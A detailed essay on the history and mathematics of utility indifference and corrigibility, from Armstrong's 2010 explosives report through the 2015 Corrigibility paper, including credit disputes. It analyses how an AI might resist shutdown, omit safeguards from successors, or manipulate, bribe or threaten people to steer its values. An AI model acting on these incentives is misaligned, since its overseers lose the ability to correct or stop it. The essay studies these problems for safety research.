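Armstrong answered that the filter applies only to X, a particular quantum event, and not to dying in general. The player's agent can only activate the detonator. X then comes out as 1 or, very occasionally, as 0, but the ticket has lost in both cases. The filter pairs worlds that share a history up to X, so it sets the utility of dying after a loss equal to the utility of surviving after a loss, which is −1. Worlds where the ticket wins never reach the measurement, and the filter doesn't change their utility. With these utilities, the policy is worth 0 again.

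The objector agreed and apologised for being dense. They blamed part of the confusion on the post's definition, which groups worlds by what the AI can observe, and most of it on their own careless reading. Armstrong said the exchange had reminded him why he had included certain things in the formalism.

The answer also requires X to be independent of the lottery. In the objector's version, the event at midnight depends on the draw, so surviving is evidence of having won. Armstrong's X is a quantum measurement whose odds are the same whatever happened at 11 pm, and he acknowledged that an agent able to manipulate those odds would break the scheme. The odds that a person presses a button, however, can depend on earlier events. The 2015 paper contains a similar trick with a coin.

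### Whether there is a utility function to adjust

All of these arguments depend on the AI having a utility function that a designer can find and edit. An early commenter on the 2010 post questioned this. The commenter argued that if an AI's evaluation of outcomes were a separable piece of code, its makers wouldn't need a filter, because they could check directly whether the code ranked the outcomes they wanted highest. If the evaluation were spread through the whole program, the makers would have nothing to apply the filter to.

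Armstrong rejected the first half of this dilemma. He argued that people can know what a utility function is without knowing which outcomes it will lead to, and that they can't imagine many of the outcomes they would dislike. Applying the filter requires enough information about u, but a simple subroutine could do it. He didn't show that a designer could find u in a program whose values have no clear location.

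A commenter in another discussion made the same difficulty concrete with a chess program. It values a win at 1, a draw at 0 and a loss at −1, but it can look only ten moves ahead. It therefore works out a substitute goal, such as being ahead in pieces ten moves from now, and never calculates the expected utility of a move at all. The defence, apparently from Armstrong, was to adjust the program's ultimate goal and let it find its own substitute. To make it indifferent to its third move, the designer chooses a default move A, and replaces U with

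V = U − EU(Z) + EU(A),

where Z is the move it actually plays and EU is expected utility under the old function. The program never needs to calculate EU(Z). It can reason that the choice of third move no longer matters, and plan to gain material after that.

The critic replied that this made the goal depend on the program's own skill, because the value of a position depends on how well the program will play from there. The original rule needed only the final position on the board. The defender saw this as the ordinary problem of predicting one's own future actions, which would be trivial for a superintelligence. That may be true, but the critic was concerned with machines that have limited computing power, and the filter gives them another quantity to estimate.

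### Whether successors would be indifferent too

An AI that builds other AIs could leave its makers with a working detonator on the original but not on the ones it built. A commenter in the later discussion of the report thought that extending the mechanism to successors and siblings would be the hard part. The commenter expected that the AI would probably spread parts of its intelligence through data centres, phones and cars, and that people would then have to choose between overlooking minor defections and shutting down technology that society depended on.

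Armstrong appears to have answered that an indifferent AI has no motive to build successors that do care. In the chess discussion, the defender of indifference went further and claimed that makers who build indifference into a self-improving AI early on can "under broad conditions" be certain that it will last.

Armstrong had one argument for this, from an exchange under the 2010 post. A commenter suggested constantly updating the value of being switched off to match the value of staying on. Armstrong took this to mean a utility function that changes with each new piece of information. He said an agent with such a function could be systematically exploited, would remove the defect when it next improved itself, and might avoid information that would change its goals in an inconvenient direction. The commenter explained that the function would stay fixed and only the value it gave to being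 stopped would change. Armstrong apologised for the confusion and said that his history-matching made such a rule work. A filtered AI therefore has no reason to drop the filter for the sake of consistency.

But indifference gives the AI no reason to put the filter into whatever it builds. Suppose the AI wants a helper for its takeover and could give it the original function u without the filter. The helper would care about the explosives and would seize the observer, which in Armstrong's example lowers the value of the plan from 99 to 98. If omitting the filter gained the AI more than one point in some other way, perhaps by getting the helper ready sooner, the AI would omit it. The AI would still have no wish to protect itself from the explosives, but its makers would lose their detonator. Armstrong's reply assumed that copying the filter wouldn't reduce the plan's value, or would at least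 reduce it less than omitting the filter would. The 2015 paper replaced the intuition with a theorem.

### An oracle that ignores its readers

The alternative use that Armstrong mentioned most often to critics was an oracle whose answers a quantum process very occasionally erases. His preference for true beliefs matters most in this case. People read almost every answer, so an oracle whose prior had been altered to make this seem impossible would see it happen nearly every time it answered.

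Suppose an oracle gains utility if its forecast of next year's harvest is correct. Without the filter, it might look for a forecast that makes itself come true, such as a prediction of ruin that persuades farmers to give up. The filter makes it judge each possible forecast by how accurate it would be if nobody read it, so it has no reason to influence the farmers.

The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, but people do read it, and this can change the outcome. Suppose the harvest would be 80 tonnes if the forecast were erased. The oracle predicts 80, the alarmed farmers plant more, and the harvest is 100. A commenter on *The germ of an idea*, who thought the proposal resembled one that Wei Dai had made two years earlier, objected that the more an oracle benefits humanity, the less relevant its predictions of what would happen if nobody could read them become. This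 objection is serious for forecasts about a society that relies on the oracle, but much weaker for mathematical questions, whose answers are the same whether or not anyone reads them.

Another commenter asked how to create indifference without taking away the AI's ability to optimise. In the harvest example, the oracle still has a reason to be accurate because its utility depends on the forecast matching the harvest. If its utility depended only on the good its answers did for readers, the filter would remove both its reason to give them a useful answer and its reason to manipulate them.

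Armstrong also wondered whether indifference could stop an AI from adapting to any countermeasure. His example was a penalty for having too large an impact on the world, which an AI might evade by finding a harmful plan that the penalty misses. If the AI had to calculate its impact as though there were no penalty, it would have no reason to look for such a plan, and a dangerous AI would predict a large impact and incur the penalty. A commenter doubted this would hold, because even an AI that couldn't take its own penalty into account might predict what a similar AI without that restriction would do, and notice how helpful that would be.

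## Armstrong's extension from explosives to changing an AI's goals

The detonator, the oracle and the impact penalty all involve an AI whose goals stay the same. But makers who aren't sure they have chosen the right goals may want to change them later, as when the chess robot's operators want it to play draughts. Armstrong extended indifference to such changes in a LessWrong post, *Proper value learning through indifference*, which another post had linked to by June 2014. He gave a fuller account in a workshop paper, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015). In this version, the agent receives an amount of utility whenever it takes on a new goal.

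### Learning values from people

In value learning, which Armstrong also calls value selection or value loading, an agent acquires its goals during development from its programmers, other people or its surroundings, instead of starting with a finished set. Armstrong compares this to the way children learn values.

The agent can't start with no values, because it would then have no motive to do anything, including learn. But its interim values give it preferences about what it learns next. If the agent can predict how people will answer a question about right and wrong, it can avoid the question or word it to get a different answer. Armstrong calls this "motivated value selection".

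An agent that learns by asking people questions could influence the answers by choosing whom to ask, or by waiting until they were tired. It could also exploit people's different reactions to formally similar cases, such as diverting a train onto someone and pushing someone in front of it in the trolley problem. If the agent generalises from simple examples, it could choose the ones that produce the verdicts it wants. A more powerful agent could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers. In the forum post, Armstrong adds that an agent might be able to steer what it learns merely by choosing the order in which it processes evidence, and that programmers would find this hard to detect.

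A commenter on the post asked why an agent that wants to know its true utility function would doctor the evidence, since scientists who want to know whether a hypothesis is true don't doctor their data. Another commenter replied that this works only if the agent can't affect whatever defines its true utility function. With an early AI, it is much easier for the makers to define the goal as whatever they enter in an input field, and the AI may be able to influence what they enter.

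### Cake or death

In Armstrong's example, based on an Eddie Izzard sketch, an agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which is correct, and it will accept the answer completely. It will then bake one cake if the programmer says "cake" and cause three deaths if the programmer says "death". If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because it values a cake and a death equally and can produce more deaths than cakes.

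Armstrong writes C(u) for the claim that u is the correct utility function, and P(C(u) | w) for the probability of that claim in a possible world w. What people tell the agent is part of the world, so this probability can differ from one world to another. The value of a world is

the sum over every u of P(C(u) | w) × u(w).

The agent chooses the action with the highest expected value, weighting each world by its probability given the evidence so far and the action.

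It is easy to get this slightly wrong by using the probability of C(u) given only the present evidence and the action. The agent then assigns each utility function a probability of 0.5 even in worlds where the programmer has settled the matter. Asking is worth

0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1,

while not asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The agent doesn't ask, because it is judging its future choices by its present values. Armstrong calls this the naive cake or death problem. With the correct formula, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

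The correct formula still fails if the agent can predict the answer. If it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", asking leads to one cake and is worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5.

| The agent's situation | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| It judges later choices by its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| It uses the correct formula and finds both answers equally likely | 2 | 1.5 |
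| It uses the correct formula and knows the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
| As above, but it can make three cakes or cause one death | 3 | 1.5 |

When the agent knows that the answer will be "cake" and cake is the harder option, it prefers to remain ignorant and cause three deaths, which Armstrong likens to plausible deniability. When cake is the easier option, the agent would give up as much as 1.5 units of utility to make sure the conversation happens.

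### When the conflict disappears

In these last two cases, the agent knows which way its values will move but keeps its present ones until it hears the answer. A consistent reasoner doesn't treat facts this way. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent, but knows that tonight's forecast will persuade them it is 80 per cent, should believe 80 per cent now. Armstrong asks for the same consistency about values. For every utility function u and every action a, he requires that

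E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u)),

where E is the expected value. He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". The agent can still learn, since asking can move its probability for cake from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but only if it considers those two results equally likely. If it is certain to hear "cake", it must already be certain that cake is right. It would then bake one cake whether or not it asked, and would gain nothing by avoiding the question.

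This condition is too weak, because some statements combine values with facts. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and doesn't yet know whether cake or death is the easy option but will find out before it acts. It expects to make three of whichever is easy, at half value each, for an expected utility of 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the moral option is the hard one, it will make only one of that, and its expected utility falls to 1. In an earlier post, *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, Armstrong remarked that the agent would much rather have manipulated or murdered the speaker than heard this. The first condition doesn't rule out this incentive, because cake and death are symmetric in the example and the probability of each stays at 0.5 throughout.

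Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold on the assumption of any fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h).

If asking would reveal that the hard option is right, then whether or not the agent asks, it must already assign zero probability to death being right, given that death is easy. Armstrong concludes that an agent that uses the correct formula and meets this condition has no reason to manipulate what it learns, but will still ask questions when the answers would improve its decisions.

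Armstrong didn't know how to build such an agent. He suggested starting with rough probabilities and adjusting them until the equations held, but couldn't say whether this would work in general or whether extreme values would distort it. He also suspected that the condition was too strong to be useful because it covers every possible fact. He thought designers might have to limit it to some facts. Under this condition, if the agent could talk a programmer into saying "death", it would have to treat the answer as no evidence.

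One commenter on the forum post thought ordinary probabilistic reasoning could handle this, because an agent that understands that people's preferences cause what they say would discount anything they say under pressure. Armstrong appears to have answered that somebody would then have to define "freely, unpressured and unmanipulated". The commenter replied that it would be enough to describe one setting in which nobody is under pressure. This is easier, but the designer must still identify human preferences in the agent's model of the world, which the commenter agreed was the hard part.

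### The price of a new goal

Armstrong's alternative drops the requirement that the agent's values form a probability distribution over utility functions. The agent has one goal at a time, and its makers can replace that goal. In the forum post, he gives the example of a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. Someone who wants the donor to switch to Oxfam can offer to give £9 to the malaria charity in return. The donor values £10 to Oxfam as much as £1 to the malaria charity, so the donor neither gains nor loses. By the same reasoning, Gandhi should agree to become a mass murderer if he is compensated for the difference, by his present values, between what he would do as himself and what he would do as a murderer.

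Armstrong first turned this into a formula that added to the agent's score whatever its old goal would lose, and then found a flaw. If the chess robot's new goal is "games of chess won, minus ten", its behaviour doesn't change, so the old goal loses nothing and the formula adds nothing. But the robot's score still falls by ten, so it would resist the change. If the new goal were "games won, plus ten", it would try to bring the change about. The Gandhi example therefore fits the formula he discarded better than the one he kept.

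The corrected version subtracts what the agent expects to score under its new goal. Let u be the present goal and v the new one. As in 2010, the signal to change goals passes through a random process that almost always lets it through, but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. Armstrong writes u→v if the signal gets through and u→u if the process blocks it. Before the change, the agent maximises

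U = u + C,

and after it,

U = v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + C.

C is the total of any payments from earlier changes. The agent's expected utility must be finite, or the difference between the two expectations might be undefined.

The robot expects to win 110 games of chess in all if its operators leave it alone. They plan to make it a draughts player tonight, after which it expects to win 30 games of draughts. To make up the difference, the formula adds 110 − 30 = 80 to its new utility, which becomes the number of draughts games it wins plus 80, so it still expects to score 110. If it prevented the change, it would win two fewer games of chess and score 108, so it lets the operators go ahead. Afterwards, the 80 is a constant and has no effect on its choices, so it plays draughts as well as it can. If it expected to win 150 games of draughts, the formula would subtract 40, and it would again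 have nothing to gain from the change.

Armstrong calls U a "meta-utility function", and one commenter pointed out that his notation is misleading. An agent whose utility function is just u + C would not care about a number that someone adds after replacing u. The rule for adding such numbers has to be part of what the agent values from the start, so U must be a single fixed function that covers all the agent's changes of goal.

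### How the agent behaves before the change

Armstrong proves that the agent acts only on u before the change and only on v afterwards, and that it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. His proof uses three smaller results, all of which apply to the chess robot.

The robot is indifferent to which new goal it gets. Whether its operators choose draughts or Go, the formula subtracts the points the robot expects to win at that game, so the new goal adds zero on average. This answers a commenter's worry that the AI might manipulate its programmers into giving it a very easy goal, since a goal worth 1,000 points would come with a deduction of 1,000.

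It also won't prepare for the new goal. If practising draughts today would raise its expected wins from 30 to 45, the payment would fall from 80 to 65, leaving its total at 110. It would give up all those future wins for one more game of chess today. Armstrong acknowledges that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. He considers this a necessary, though perhaps undesirable, part of indifference.

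In the third and stranger result, the robot gives up chess games it could have won. Suppose it can win five extra games in a tournament today or eight in one next week, but not both, and it knows that it will become a draughts player tomorrow. It waits for next week's tournament, but by then it plays draughts and never enters. It waits because its compensation depends on how much chess it would have won if the signal had failed, and in that case it would have won the eight games. An ordinary chess player who couldn't prevent the change would take the five. The agent's makers lose these games too, so its indifference wastes work whenever it can see a change coming.

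### What changed after 2010

The 2010 correction is the special case in which v and u are the same, whereas the later agent survives the signal and pursues a new goal. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) later named the two effects "effective disbelief", in which an agent acts as if an event could never happen, and "seamless transition", in which it moves from one reward function to another.

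The later method also works for any number of changes, because the compensation for each one is added to the constant C. Suppose the draughts player's operators next want it to play Go. It still expects to win 30 games of draughts if they leave it alone, and would expect to win five games of Go if they make the switch.

| Current goal | Utility function U | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | chess wins | 110 |
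| Draughts | draughts wins + 80 | 110 |
| Go | Go wins + 105 | 110 |

The last constant is 80 + 30 − 5. None of the changes alters the agent's expected score, so at the start it expects the same total as a robot that will play chess forever.

The timing also differs, because the agent calculates the payment when the change happens, using what it knows by then. If the draughts-playing robot has been lucky and now expects 45 wins instead of 30, the payment for moving to Go is 40 instead of 25, and the robot keeps the benefit of its luck. This should deal with Bostrom's objection to the first filter without sorting possible worlds by their history, as the 2010 method did.

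The 2015 paper still uses groups of worlds for the original off switch, but it also contains a simpler method that Armstrong had not found in 2010. He describes each world by a set of physical variables, one of which records whether the signal got through. He then gives each world where the signal got through the utility of the world that differs only in that variable. Armstrong says this obviously achieves indifference, but whether it does depends on which variables he means. If they include what the AI does later, changing only the signal variable gives a world where the process blocked the signal and the AI stopped anyway, which is no better for the AI than being shut down. The method works if the variables are limited to things that determine how events unfold, such as starting conditions and the results of chance events.

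### Who is allowed to change the goal

Several commenters thought the agent would be too compliant. One objected that it wouldn't resist a saboteur or an accident any more than it would resist its programmers. Armstrong seems to have replied that the agent gets its compensating reward only for changes that meet set criteria, such as certain kinds of conversation with certain people, and will resist any others. The critic then imagined an AI that was short of memory and replaced its goal with something more compact. The same answer applies, since the agent would get no reward for an unapproved change and would lose by making it. But this doesn't help if the wrong person gains access to the approved channel. Another commenter pointed out that the AI would then switch from promoting human welfare to making paperclips without complaint. Armstrong had said in the post that the formula doesn't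 determine when or how goals should change, and that an agent with stupid criteria will change its goals in stupid ways.

The first critic also thought "value learning" was the wrong name for a method that keeps the AI from resisting while people impose values on it. Armstrong's later post *Learning values versus indifference* concedes much of this. An indifferent agent has no incentive to manipulate or preserve the learning process.

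Another reader noticed that the extension doesn't satisfy conservation of expected ethics. The robot knows that it will value draughts tomorrow but still values only chess today. The reply, evidently from Armstrong, was that an ideal moral reasoner couldn't predict changes in its own values, and that he had settled for an agent that doesn't care about such changes.

### The version that the joint paper cites

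Soares and colleagues credit the technique they adapt to "Armstrong (forthcoming)". They list the paper as "AI Motivated Value Selection", accepted for the first International Workshop on AI and Ethics, held at the AAAI conference in Austin in January 2015. It appears in the proceedings, edited by Toby Walsh, under its final title, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. The joint paper was for the same workshop, but MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced its release on 18 October 2014, three months before the workshop, which explains the word "forthcoming" and probably the different title. The reference list doesn't include the 2010 report.

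"Armstrong's version" in the joint paper therefore means the indifference method in the 2015 workshop paper, and the closest match is the formula for a change of goals. Soares and colleagues write U_N for the agent's normal goal and U_S for the goal of shutting down. With these in place of u and v, and no earlier payments, Armstrong's formula becomes

U_S − E(U_S | the signal gets through) + E(U_N | the process blocks the signal).

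The joint paper has the same two correction terms, but calculates them according to whether anyone presses the button. The agent can influence this, unlike Armstrong's random process. Soares and colleagues call their method "a variation on" Armstrong's. According to *Forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas* (2015), Fallenstein, who co-wrote the joint paper, later explained in a post that it doesn't exactly reflect Armstrong's approach.

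Soares and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong about how much the difference matters. They write that his version avoids one fault in their own, the agent's unwillingness to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Armstrong lists much the same fault as a problem for indifference in general and suggests that a small tweak might fix it.

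## How the joint paper came about and who is credited with what

Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's forthcoming workshop paper "introduces" a technique for achieving and maintaining utility indifference. Armstrong had already introduced one in 2010, in a document FHI's publications page lists as Technical Report 2010-1. A reader who relied on the joint paper's references would date the idea more than four years too late and would not learn about the detonator. Other documents show where people discussed the idea and when the joint paper appeared, but not how four authors at two institutes came to write it.

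### From a forum post to a workshop in Texas

Much of the early discussion took place in public on LessWrong. Armstrong linked to his report in the comments under his original post, but few people seem to have noticed, since the user who started the thread *utility indifference 2010 by fhi researcher* believed that nobody had yet posted a link. Readers discussed the idea again under the post *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"*, starting with the question *What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?* The forum's old wiki also had an entry on utility indifference, which mentioned Armstrong and described an AI surrounded by explosives.

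Armstrong went on writing about related problems. LessWrong's page on corrigibility includes his post *Cake, or death!*, dated 25 October 2012, and by June 2014 he had extended indifference to cover changes of goal. Yudkowsky and Soares also posted on LessWrong, so a researcher at MIRI could have followed this work without visiting Oxford or having a private conversation, though visits or conversations may also have happened.

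MIRI released *Corrigibility* on 18 October 2014 and said it described a new problem area in "Friendly AI" research, the institute's usual name at the time for work on making AI safe and beneficial. Two days later, Soares introduced the subject on LessWrong in a post that called it a research subfield. The AAAI workshops took place in Austin on 25 and 26 January 2015, and MIRI later added the slides of Soares's talk to its announcement. Including Armstrong's own paper, the workshop received two papers that discussed utility indifference.

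Neither the joint paper nor the announcement explains how Armstrong joined the project or which author wrote which part.

### Authors, money and affiliations

The first page of the joint paper lists Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky under MIRI and Armstrong under FHI. A footnote says that MIRI supported the research, and the paper mentions no other funder. MIRI's announcement similarly emphasizes MIRI's role, calling the three MIRI authors the institute's Friendly AI research team, then adding that Armstrong was "also" a co-author.

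FHI nevertheless counted the paper among its publications. Its listing puts Armstrong third, ahead of Yudkowsky. MIRI's copy puts him last, but it groups the authors by institute, so his position there may only reflect the layout. The order of names is therefore a poor guide to who did what. People have since called the paper a MIRI paper and a MIRI/FHI paper. One writer called it a statement of Yudkowsky's position, despite knowing that all four authors had contributed.

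Of the eight works in the reference list, three came from FHI (two by Bostrom and Armstrong's forthcoming paper) and one from MIRI (Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter). So the authors are unlikely to have left out the 2010 report to play down Oxford's part. They may have just cited the latest version of Armstrong's idea, which was also the closest to their own formula.

Armstrong had a formal connection with MIRI at some point. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), a paper on AI that would change the world as little as possible, lists him at both FHI and MIRI and gives MIRI's address in Berkeley. It lists Benjamin Levinstein only at FHI. There is some doubt about when Armstrong's connection began, because the manuscript is dated 2015 but came out in May 2017. Both of his papers for the January 2015 workshop list only FHI. He could have joined MIRI after writing them,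 or already had a position there and not listed it. The title page of the 2017 paper also doesn't say what his position at MIRI was, so the double affiliation is weak evidence about his role when the four wrote *Corrigibility*.

### The word "corrigibility"

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggested the word "corrigible" in May 2014, when Yudkowsky asked on Facebook for help naming the concept. Miles proposed the phrase "corrigible reasoning", using the adjective in its dictionary sense of capable of being corrected or reformed, and remarked that AIs which didn't fit the definition would be "incorrigible". In the joint paper, which came out five months later, Soares and colleagues use "corrigible", the whole phrase "corrigible reasoning", and "incorrigible" for the opposite behaviour, but they don't mention Miles.

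In a forum discussion some years later, Yudkowsky wrote that he had coined the term himself after some brainstorming, possibly at a MIRI workshop, though he warned that his memory of his own life was "worryingly fallible". Someone else in the discussion was 94 per cent sure that the word had come from Miles, and a search turned up the Facebook comment. Yudkowsky accepted that Miles had invented the word, but thought it worth distinguishing naming the concept from inventing it.

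Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, had made the same distinction in 2017, when he wrote that he believed Yudkowsky had introduced the concept and Miles had named it. The Facebook thread partly supports this. It shows that Yudkowsky had a concept in need of a name by May 2014, but not how much of that concept came from colleagues.

The episode is a reason for caution about other recollections of this period. Yudkowsky was central to the work and was trying to be accurate, but he still misremembered where its best-known word came from. A dated comment could settle that question, but much of what follows relies on recollection alone.

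### A formula that is not in the 2010 report

Armstrong gets more credit on Arbital, where Yudkowsky wrote most of the alignment articles, than in the joint paper. Arbital's article on utility indifference calls his FHI report the "first proposal ever floated" for solving the shutdown problem, and the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility. It adds that Armstrong invented the problem of utility indifference in the report but didn't solve it. The claim is more believable because Yudkowsky had little to gain by crediting someone at another institute. But it was made in hindsight, since Armstrong's report is about destroying an AI with explosives, not about an AI that shuts itself down, and it appeared four years before Miles suggested the word "corrigibility".

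The article then sets out the solution that it says the report proposed. The AI has a normal utility function, U_X, and a second one, U_Y, for suspending itself safely. It follows U_X as long as nobody has pressed the switch. After a press it follows U_Y + θ, where

θ = (highest expected utility attainable under U_X) − (highest expected utility attainable under U_Y).

Suppose the chess robot expects 110 wins if its operators leave it running, and its second utility function gives 20 points for a safe shutdown and none for anything else. Then θ is 110 − 20 = 90. After the operators press the button, the robot scores 20 + 90 = 110 if it shuts down safely and 90 if it keeps playing, so it shuts down. Before then, it expects 110 whether or not they press it.

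Armstrong's report doesn't include the second utility function, U_Y. The robot in the report would still count chess wins after its operators switched it off, so it could score 110 + 100 = 210 if it found a way to keep playing. A robot that has to switch itself off therefore needs U_Y.

| Version | What the AI values | What triggers the correction | Size of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's 2010 report | One utility function throughout | A random process lets the explosives go off | Expected utility if the explosives fail, minus expected utility if they work |
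| Armstrong's 2015 workshop paper | An old goal, then a new one | A random process lets the signal for a change through | Expected score on the old goal if the signal fails, minus expected score on the new goal if it gets through |
| Soares and colleagues | A normal goal, then shutdown | The programmers, or the agent itself, cause a button press | Expected normal utility without a press, minus expected shutdown utility with one |
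| Arbital's account of the 2010 report | A normal goal, then suspension | Someone presses a switch | Best attainable normal utility, minus best attainable suspension utility |

Arbital's formula is much closer to the two later papers than to the report it cites. Yudkowsky most likely described the version he had worked on and attributed it to the document where the idea began. The old wiki entry, which describes explosives and uses a single utility function, is a better guide to what Armstrong wrote in 2010.

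The mix-up makes the 2010 report seem closer to the joint paper than it was. Armstrong deserves credit for a formula with two goals, but he published it in his later work on changing an AI's values. The separate utility function for shutting down and the button that the agent can influence come from the joint paper.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky also credits himself and Fallenstein with the argument that such an agent won't bother to keep its shutdown function. Nothing in the published papers confirms or contradicts this. All four authors make the objection in the joint paper, and Armstrong describes much the same fault in his own workshop paper. The objection doesn't depend on Arbital's mistake about the formula, because the 2010 correction has a similar weakness.

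### What MIRI remembers of its workshops

A later and longer recollection appears in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. A LessWrong post, *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), reproduces the relevant passages. MIRI's researchers recall that they wanted outside researchers to work on an AI's tendency to protect its goals, partly because the problem seemed relatively easy to explain. They reduced it to an AI with two utility functions and a button that switches between them. The AI had to let people press the button, leave the button's code alone, and build the same button into any other AI it designed.

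The passages are written as a conversation with an imagined computer scientist who keeps suggesting solutions. One is to write a few lines of code that swap the two functions, which fails for the same reason as a simple stop routine. Another is a single function that equals the first before a press and the second afterwards. The AI will then try to cause or prevent a press, depending on which function is easier to satisfy. Scaling the two so that the AI expects equal utility from both works only for a moment, because any setback makes shutdown the better option. Soares and colleagues made the last two points in the same order in 2014, so the recollection agrees with the paper on the mathematics.

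The workshop participants were mathematicians of various kinds, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and "nobody came up with a really good idea". The text doesn't give the number of workshops, their dates or the time people spent on the problem.

In the LessWrong comments on the new paper, one person reported that corrigibility was discussed at the second MIRIx workshop in Boston, part of a series of locally organised events that MIRI supported, and that the participants were writing up results that built on the paper. Another commenter, apparently Soares, mentioned a technical report from "the last workshop" on how to weigh one utility function against another. He also said that MIRI's researchers were producing results faster than they were writing them up, and that they had taken a while to notice one of the flaws in their first formula. At least some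 of the workshops therefore took place around the time of the paper's release, and people kept working on the problem afterwards.

MIRI's researchers also regret having described the problem as a choice between normal operation and shutdown. They wanted to understand how an AI could take one more yes-or-no answer from people into its preferences without ignoring, removing or manipulating the source of the answer. They now wish they had called it something like the "preference-learning problem". Armstrong had framed it almost this way in his own paper for the Austin workshop. The main text of MIRI's account mentions neither him nor FHI.

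Two of its statements about names also need correcting or qualifying. It says "we" named the problem corrigibility, which leaves out Miles. It also says the 2014 paper introduced the term "AI alignment problem". The workshop version of *Corrigibility* refers to a system "aligned with its programmers' motivations", but doesn't contain that term. An earlier version may have used it, or the writers may have had another document in mind.

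How MIRI uses the workshops matters more than these details. According to the LessWrong post, a draft of the online resources gave technical intuitions from this research as the real reason MIRI is so confident that alignment is hard. The published text makes a more cautious claim about the workshops alone, and says that people have put far less effort into the problem than into string theory. A failed search by capable mathematicians is some evidence that a problem is difficult, but the strength of that evidence is hard to judge without knowing how many people searched and for how long.

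One commenter on the post objected that the problem may be unsolvable because the toy model assumes expected utility maximisation and separates beliefs from goals. Another defended expected utility theory as the best available model of rational agents, even if it isn't the final one. If the first commenter is right, the participants might have failed because of the kind of agent they were asked to design, and a different kind might be easier to correct.

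## The 2015 paper's model of a shutdown button

The commenters who disagreed about the workshops were arguing about an expected utility maximiser with an off switch, which *Corrigibility* defines exactly. Soares and colleagues reduce the problem to three steps, in which the agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed a button, and acts again. They use the button as a test case for a broader property.

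### What makes an agent corrigible

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. At a minimum, they want four things from it:

- It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers about the damage.
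- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it rewrites itself or builds new systems. It therefore creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

"Corrigibility" treats failure to produce corrigible agents as reason enough to give up on a project or an entire approach. But its list of what makes an agent corrigible is a description, not a formal definition, and the paper acknowledges that it isn't yet clear what corrigible behaviour involves.

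*Corrigibility* considers one shortcut besides penalties: making the agent uncertain about its own utility function so that it has a reason to listen to people. Suppose the programmers tell it to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and expect to be able to stop it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist being turned off, because then it could no longer drug anyone. Its uncertainty makes it willing to learn facts that its instructions treat as relevant, but gives it no reason to accept a correction to the instructions themselves.

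### Three steps and two utility functions

Shutting a system down is a crude form of correction, and Soares and colleagues chose it as a small version of the whole problem.

In the paper's model, the agent first takes an action, a1, from a finite set. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, which includes whether they pressed it and may include other information. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2. Its utility function, U, assigns a number to each combination of a1, o and a2.

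The agent plans backwards. For each first action and each observation that could follow, it finds the second action with the highest utility. It then averages these utilities over the possible observations, weighted by how likely each one is after that first action, and chooses the first action with the highest average. The first action can affect the chance that the button is pressed, so the agent can use it to jam the button, reassure the programmers or alarm them.

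The programmers have two utility functions. The normal utility function, U_N, is their first attempt at writing down what they want the agent to achieve. They want a shutdown button because U_N may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility function, U_S, rewards the agent for shutting down safely. The programmers need to combine the two into a single function, U.

Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers have a suitable U_S, and say in a footnote that this is unrealistic. In *Shutdown problem*, a short Arbital entry, Yudkowsky (2016) likewise treats writing U_S and combining it with U_N as separate tasks. He wants a function whose best outcome is that the AI suspends itself to disk without leaving behind a hidden copy that would pursue the old goal or take over all the matter in the universe to keep the original off.

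### Five requirements for a solution

The paper lists five requirements, which Soares and colleagues call desiderata, for the combined function:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in any other way.
4. U gives the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
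5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Without Requirement 5, a machine that never did anything would satisfy the list. The list is narrower than the description of corrigibility. It doesn't require the agent to repair a broken button, and it covers deception only where lying would make a button press more or less likely.

Some later writers have blurred this difference. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, presents the four-part description as the original statement of the shutdown problem and contrasts it with a narrower version by Elliott Thornley. Thornley's agent must shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause a press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. But the 2015 paper already has a narrow version, with five requirements. Thornley's conditions closely match all but the one about successors.

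Thorstad also drops the ban on causing shutdown from his own version, because it may be good for an agent to encourage people to stop it when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Soares and colleagues were thinking of a different case, an agent that does harm to get the reward for shutting down.

### Why a fixed reward for shutdown fails

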